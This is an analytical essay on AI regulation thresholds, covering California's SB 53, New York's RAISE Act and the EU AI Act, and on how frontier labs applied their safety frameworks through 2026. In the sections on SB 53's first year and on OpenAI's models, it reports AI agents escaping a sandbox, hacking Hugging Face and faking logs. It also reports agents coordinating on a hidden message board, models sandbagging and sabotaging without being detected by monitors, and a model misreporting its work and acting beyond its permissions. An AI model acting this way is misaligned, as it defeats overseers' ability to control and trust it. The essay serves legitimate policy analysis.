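California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. A smaller company that passes the compute threshold must publish a basic report on each new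 model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Soon after the signing, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed this power, which a California State Assembly analysis lists among several concessions to opponents. They instead required the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature does not have to adopt them. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue test from $100 million.

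New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger one, if they cost more than $5 million. In March 2026, before the law took effect, New York rewrote it to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version replaced the spending test with a revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new definition of a frontier model, in the bill text from the New York State Senate, does not mention distillation. A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability and still fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so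 this change made it easier for capable models to fall outside the law.

New York is also stricter than California in requiring developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator can write rules to implement the law as needed, while California's agency has no such broad power. The same article warns that federal agencies may challenge both laws, under orders from President Trump to act against burdensome state AI laws.

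| Law | Compute threshold | Company test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member governments object |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | The Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |

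Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law of very similar scope. It was the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

### How better training erodes a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which supports compute thresholds, calls this a key challenge and cites work by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Their range of five to 14 months means a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models, so the present rate could be quite different.

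If efficiency triples every year, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 (10^25 divided by 27) in three years. The table shows how much the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10^25 | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
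| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.4 years |

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and training one with 3.7 × 10^23 costs about $500,000. At the threefold annual rate, the gap between the EU and California thresholds equals about two years of progress.

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time because developers keep spending more on training, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reports that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5-billion-fold over 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A model that was exceptional when the law passed will soon be ordinary compared with the newest ones.

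Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they should lower it as efficiency improves. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they should raise it as developers spend more. At the rates above, a threshold of 10^26 should fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years for the first purpose, or rise to about 9 × 10^27 for the second, which is almost 2,500 times as high.

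California has chosen the second purpose. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition fitted to models "at the frontier", so the department will probably recommend raising the threshold as long as training runs keep growing. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The export limit on computers also rose with the market.

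*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that regulators could serve the first purpose by running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than any before it. Because such tests are imprecise, regulators would also need a large safety margin. This would help if efficiency gains eroded the threshold gradually, but after a sudden gain, the first model to benefit would already have fallen below the old threshold.

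### Gains that come after training

A model can also become more capable without more training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into gains from more computation during use, from better surrounding software and from access to restricted assets.

More computation at the time of use lets a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 10% of its attempts, and a program can check automatically whether each attack works. With 30 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. The amount of computation counted for training is the same whether the user runs one attempt or 30.

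This can let a small model catch up with a much larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with about four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), level with OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest setting. Training a model of that size on 36 trillion fragments of text takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each fragment. That is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

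Surrounding software, often called scaffolding, gives a model tools, a memory and a procedure for dividing up work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate scaffolding around Anthropic's Claude Code. Scaffolding is cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy a design once it is public.

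The effect of restricted assets, such as classified data on pathogens or weapons, is hard to estimate because few people can test it. But Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training would have.

These gains undermine the law less if the model is already above the threshold, because its developer has continuing duties. Even then, a risk assessment from before the release may soon be out of date. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but a customer who writes better scaffolding has not modified the model. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want developers to keep monitoring models after release and to assess what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. They would keep the rules about models and add these measures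 to them.

### The case for counting anyway

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training whether a model will cross it. Companies have to plan large training runs months ahead, when they reserve the chips, but they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. Early warning is very useful if the safeguards take longer to build than the model takes to train.

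The operation count is also harder to dispute than a test score. The leading score on ARC-AGI-3 varied by 30 percentage points depending on the setup, and a company facing an expensive duty would have reason to argue for the lower score. But outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations a developer used, so a regulator needs access to the company's records. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

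A high threshold also spares small developers. At the prices in the earlier example, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so no university laboratory or new company will cross the threshold by accident. Developers that do cross it must assess their model and publish information about it, which costs little compared with training. A compute threshold is much easier to defend as a trigger for these duties than as a limit above which training is illegal, because wrongly covering a harmless model adds only a small expense for its developer. The opposite mistake, in which a capable model falls below the threshold and nobody has to examine it, becomes more common as training becomes more efficient.

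AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related case for the three state laws, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument holds for the laws' duties, which let developers choose their own safeguards. But the threshold that determines which developers have those duties is itself a detailed rule, so it can go out of date.

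### Regulating companies instead of models

The main alternative is to regulate companies, which Goemans and colleagues list as a complement to rules about models. A company with the best researchers and the most chips is a likely source of the next jump, whether that jump comes from more training, better training or better scaffolding. Duties on companies would also cover experimental models that never reach the public. Many safeguards, such as protecting whistleblowers and preventing theft, already concern the whole company.

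The revenue tests in California and New York help only partly, because a company must pass the compute threshold before its revenue counts. If training became so efficient that a dangerous model took only 10^25 operations, neither law would apply to a rich company that built one and had never trained a larger model.

Revenue is also a lagging indicator. A new laboratory could spend a billion dollars on a model and sell nothing, and California would not require it to publish a safety framework until the year after its sales passed $500 million. A test based on spending on AI research and computing power would cover such a laboratory sooner, and New York's original law used something close to this. Any company-level test would still miss a small firm that distils a powerful model or adds good scaffolding to a free one. Drafters could reduce the gaps by covering developers that meet either the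 compute test or the company test, whereas California and New York require both for most duties.

### A start date tied to technical standards

The EU briefly considered using a trigger to decide when part of the AI Act would apply. The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to follow a year later. But the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late.

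In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other guidance were ready, or 12 months after for regulated products. If it never confirmed this, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These backstop dates were sensible because companies help write the standards and could otherwise have postponed the law by working slowly.

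The final text of 2026 dropped the trigger and made the backstops fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, since the proposal might have given them only six months' notice. But finishing the standards early could no longer bring the duties forward, so every company got the longest delay the proposal had allowed.

The delay for high-risk uses is 16 months. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Neither the proposal nor the final text tied the start date to AI capabilities, so a jump in capabilities during the delay would not shorten it. The delay did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since August 2025.

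### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to the news site Mission Local.

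The obstacle was the definition of a critical safety incident, not the compute threshold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines this definition in detail. It has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

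Arnold and Llerena found each of these conditions arguable. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. An investigation published in late August found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger than it was when the official testified. An increased risk of catastrophe is still hard to prove from an incident that injured nobody.

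Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need an investigation to find out whether these conditions are met, although a report is meant to give the government the facts that would justify an investigation. They would require developers to report any unexpected event that reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or a failure of security, and would let regulators refine the list. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California. Illinois's governor signed its law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. New York's regulator may be able to clarify what counts as deception or greater risk, but it presumably cannot add a category the statute leaves out.

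The incident changed some minds. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and stood to benefit from being proved right, but SB 1047 would at least have required yearly outside audits. By November the governor's office was recommending compulsory standards and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

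It is harder to say what else SB 53 achieved. Its supporters see it mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws, but it missed the most informative event of its first year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check that evidence. The checking had barely begun. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", and the first public summary of incident reports was not due until January 2027.

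### The White House accord

The federal government took a different approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord, under which companies should monitor the abilities and behaviour of their most advanced models and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor should also check the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole arrangement.

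The accord appears to contain no threshold. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a number of operations, a level of ability or any other condition that would trigger a further response. Without one, the accord cannot go out of date as a threshold of 10^26 operations can. But a jump in capability would not change what the companies have promised, and each company can decide which models count as advanced and what its auditor's findings require.

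The accord's promise of an outside audit goes further on paper than California's law, which only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. But California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, while the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Under the text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but neither account describes an event that would require them to consider doing so.

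## What happened when frontier labs reached their own thresholds

Unlike the White House accord, the leading AI companies' frontier safety frameworks contain capability thresholds. Several models have come close enough to a threshold to force a decision, so the companies' record is the most direct evidence of how such thresholds work for AI.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it the following year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a given ability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined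 users from getting such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

The hard part is finding out whether a model has the ability. Ideally, researchers would give a model and basic equipment to capable people with no relevant training, ask them to make a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can set similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests are just questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these questions is probably not dangerous, but a good score doesn't establish a danger, because the model may still be of little use in a laboratory.

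A framework sets out how a developer will keep the promise. The developer chooses which threats to cover, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models at intervals, adds safeguards when a model gets close, and names the people who must approve the result. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute had quadrupled, and at least every three months. A model passed only if it would probably stay below the threshold even with six times the effective compute. This safety margin was larger than the fourfold increase that triggered the next test, so no model should have been able to cross a threshold between tests.

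That reasoning holds only if ability rises smoothly and testers can tell how close the threshold is. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted to some small lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company thought this posed little risk because abilities were improving fairly smoothly. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure, saying nobody could yet predict how large a margin was needed. That was probably true, but the margin was also the policy's main protection against a sudden jump in ability.

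### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. The table compares three of these frameworks.

| | Anthropic, before February 2026 | OpenAI, from April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Abilities that require a higher "AI Safety Level" (ASL) | "High" and "Critical" levels in three fields | "Critical Capability Levels" |
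| Safeguards | Detailed up to ASL-3, largely undefined above it | Described for High, not yet specified for Critical | Chosen by the company case by case |
| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment | No release at High, no further development at Critical | A hold on the model, or extra protocols such as more precise tests |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. It rates an ability High if it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer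 decide. In both companies, executives with a commercial interest in releasing a model judge whether it is safe enough.

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions, which include confirming that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. The public acknowledgment is an escape cost of the kind Lohmann proposed, though probably a small one for a company whose rival has just taken the same step.

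### The first crossings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies applied safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their model could help a novice make a weapon, though neither had established that it could.

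Anthropic (2026) later called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

When AI capability can jump suddenly, acting on doubt is a good habit because it starts the response before anyone has proof. It was also manageable in these cases. Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and a company can tolerate a false alarm that requires it to run a classifier. It would be much less willing to accept a year's delay on the same evidence. Doubt also makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other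 companies and governments, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied it, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. That argument is at least about danger rather than expense, although the timing invites suspicion.

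### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include this commitment. Karnofsky, who had written the primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by hostile governments is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish more, including a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the company went ahead with them. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic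 will grade itself on in public but does not have to meet.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this had not yet happened. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Some of the later safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND, for example, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would defeat their purpose.

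The strength of the argument about competition depends on what a developer gains by continuing while its rival pauses. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both pause and 1 if neither does, while a developer that pauses alone gets 0 and its rival gets 2. A developer should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pause. Public pause commitments help because they raise that estimate, and dropping one makes a rival less likely to pause too. But if continuing while the rival pauses yields 4 instead of 2, each developer does better by continuing whatever it expects its rival to do, and only outside enforcement will help. Anthropic's reasoning fits the second case better. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic believes this, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

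Even the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, though only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, broadened this exception into the escape clause tied to a rival's conduct. Version 3.0 still makes some promises depend on rivals, but safer rivals now make Anthropic's obligations stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match their safeguards and delay its own models until it does. It also promises to delay them if it is clearly in the lead.

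This changes the default when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. The old policy kept the strong safeguards in force in that case, while the new one leaves the weaker safeguards in place. The change matters because rivals rarely reveal how good their safeguards are, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. As with sunset clauses, the default that applies when nobody can show whether the conditions are met may matter more than the conditions themselves.

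Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own performance. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and the public version of the report leaves out important information, although since April 2026 the trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request one.

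Williams and Freund report other critics' complaints that Anthropic had made the pause commitment look more binding than it was. Many people had taken it as binding despite the escape clause, and the company had not corrected them. Those people now have less reason to believe its new promises.

Their distrust is partly justified. Anthropic changed the policy because the promise looked too burdensome to keep, before it had ever forced the company to pause. Anthropic did not claim that the dangers had turned out smaller than it had feared, which was Congress's justification for relaxing the Delaney clause. Changing the policy because of the burden is time inconsistency, even if one accepts the company's explanation. But the explanation makes the change more honest than invoking the escape clause later, when Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing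 risk.

### An ability without a threshold

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model soon proved able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

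Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and the company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in those areas. It restricted the model largely because of the model's hacking ability, which version 3.0 of the policy did not mention. The rewrite had not removed a binding rule, though, because the older policy had listed cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment", with no safeguards attached.

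OpenAI's framework would have treated the same model differently. One of its tests for High cyber capability is whether a model automates the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities, which Mythos Preview evidently did. A developer following OpenAI's rules could not have released it without safeguards against misuse.

The episode illustrates what Hart calls a residual control right. The policy gave no instruction, so the model's owner had to decide. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously and quickly, about six weeks after its staff got access. It had also, for the first time, held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review. A list of thresholds could not have led to a better decision unless its drafters had thought to include hacking. But no outsider could have known beforehand that Anthropic would decide this way, and nothing required it to do so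 again.

In practice, Anthropic repeated the approach when it later released one model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lifts these limits for a few trusted partners. Yet the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had no threshold for cyber abilities. Anthropic could easily have written one by then, because it had already shown what response it thought right.

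Anthropic has also faced a complaint about a rule that did apply. Its policy requires that when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, it publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that some partners had the model well before 7 April, so the discussion came late. The complaint is right only if giving a model to a few dozen organisations counts as public deployment, and the policy leaves Anthropic to interpret its terms.

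### OpenAI reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

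OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many Astra tasks stayed paused until they could meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

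It is less clear that the halt rule caused the pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold. But OpenAI did not cite the rule. It cited the threshold, the Hugging Face break-in and rapid progress in its research. Some training and testing of Astra also continued, though OpenAI could fairly reply that its finding was preliminary and that the rule allows work to resume once someone has specified the safeguards. The pause is consistent with the rule on that reading, but a worried company with no framework might have done much the same.

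OpenAI had to write those safeguards after the ability appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. Of the six parts of a trigger, OpenAI had settled the variable and the level but had not specified most of the response. It wrote the rest of the response within weeks, while also dealing with a break-in.

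On 3 September, less than four weeks after its preliminary finding, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that it met the Critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access to the strongest cyber abilities remained limited to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the other safeguards, including better isolation of the model, encryption of its stored versions and monitoring of everything it does with tools.

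Safeguards completed in four weeks could reflect good preparation or an easy standard, and the evidence is mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But it was also harder to monitor. In tests that instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The executives who wanted to release Astra also decided that its safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders have little basis for judging which explanation is right.

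One of OpenAI's new measures is a better trigger than the threshold itself. If automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, ideally within 30 minutes. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work, even if they are still unsure whether the breach is real. The trigger also responds to what a model does, so nobody has to predict which ability will appear next. But the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors, and it fails if a model learns to evade it.

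OpenAI has started to rewrite the framework because models are now reaching the levels it describes, most of which date from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The rewrite could fill in the missing safeguards or make the Critical level less demanding, and readers will be able to tell the difference only if OpenAI explains each change.

### The model OpenAI shelved

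On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was also less honest about what it had and had not done, and more prone to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

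No capability threshold seems to have required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but did not name a rule (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The nearest provision in the Preparedness Framework concerns models that undermine their safeguards, for instance through deception. OpenAI treats this as a research category, which it studies but has set no threshold for. If a model also has a High or Critical ability, the company must show that its safeguards would withstand such behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra probably had such an ability, so OpenAI might have failed its own test by releasing it. But OpenAI publicly explained the decision by comparing the model with the previous one.

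A rule that a new model must not behave worse than the last one needs no forecast, and it can catch problems that nobody put on a list. But it covers only behaviour, so it may not be enough after a jump in capability. A model that can do ten times as much as the last one would pass if it deceived users just as often, although its lies could do far more damage.

The decision also delayed customers' access to a better model by only about a month, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

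### The record against the three tests

The companies quickly noticed new abilities that they were testing for. Anthropic saw signs of a leap while Mythos Preview was still in training, and OpenAI flagged Astra almost four weeks before its release. They did worse at noticing how their models behaved. OpenAI did not know that its agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board for months before the Hugging Face break-in. Testing is also becoming less informative. Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company relies more on staff opinions and noisy trends. Anthropic also found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

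It is harder to judge whether the companies carried out the planned response, because they kept changing the plan. The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. In April, Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already included Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such people more productive. It said it had not meant this and would probably revise the text. In May, it changed the threshold to require that a model substitute for scarce, world-leading experts.

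Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a threshold that an ordinary research assistant would cross is useless. The company also announced the problem before fixing it, and crossing the threshold would mainly have required it to extend existing safeguards to more uses. Even so, Anthropic reworded a limit within two months of releasing a model that arguably exceeded it, and no outside body had to agree. It also changed its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July. Each revision may have been an improvement, but a threshold that a company can redefine this easily gives outsiders little assurance about the next model. Separating assessors from decision-makers, as all five successful programmes studied by McCray and colleagues did, would help more than better wording.

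Both frameworks still influence decisions, but Anthropic's no longer serves the purpose it was best known for. It began as a promise to stop under stated conditions and is now mainly a system for disclosing risks. Disclosure is useful if somebody can act on it. Anthropic could state in a Risk Report that the danger from AI was unacceptably high and that it was going ahead anyway, provided its board and the trust approved.

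The most cautious decisions of 2026, to restrict Mythos Preview and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, were based on judgement rather than a threshold. This reflects well on the people involved, but less than it seems to, because companies publicise their restraint and outsiders rarely hear about the times executives considered holding a model back and released it anyway. None of this has tested the companies under real pressure either. OpenAI's delays lasted weeks, whereas security against the most capable state hackers could take years to build, and a company that had to wait for it would see its rivals release several generations of models in the meantime.

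## A threshold on the pace of AI research

Most capability thresholds are based on what a single model can do, but Anthropic has one based on how fast models are improving. The company meets it when AI-driven research doubles the rate of progress, so a capability jump is itself the trigger. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based partly on forecasts that outsiders could not see.

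### How the wording changed

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. The threshold would be met if Anthropic observed or projected as much growth in one year as two years would bring at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was a one-year increase of about 1,200-fold, which the company rounded to 1,000.

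Anthropic's current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" two years of baseline progress in one year.

The new baseline is harder to beat than the old one, which was an average that included slower years. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. If effective compute sped up as much, the industry would have nearly met the old 2024 test while people were still doing almost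 all the research.

Version 3.4 also requires that automated research plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from hiring or extra computing power would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The 2024 test already allowed projections, so the words "observe or expect" were a limited change.

The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which new algorithms depend equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If AI doubles the researchers' work but computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). If algorithms account for half of all progress,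 the overall pace then rises by only about 20%. To double the overall pace, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work about ninefold.

This is why large productivity figures aren't conclusive. Kwa (2026) estimates that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. In informal polls that October, staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. The polls are rough evidence, but even if both figures are right, the overall pace could be below or above 2.

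### From "less than 2" to "met"

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2 as of 15 July |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that it has missed one before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
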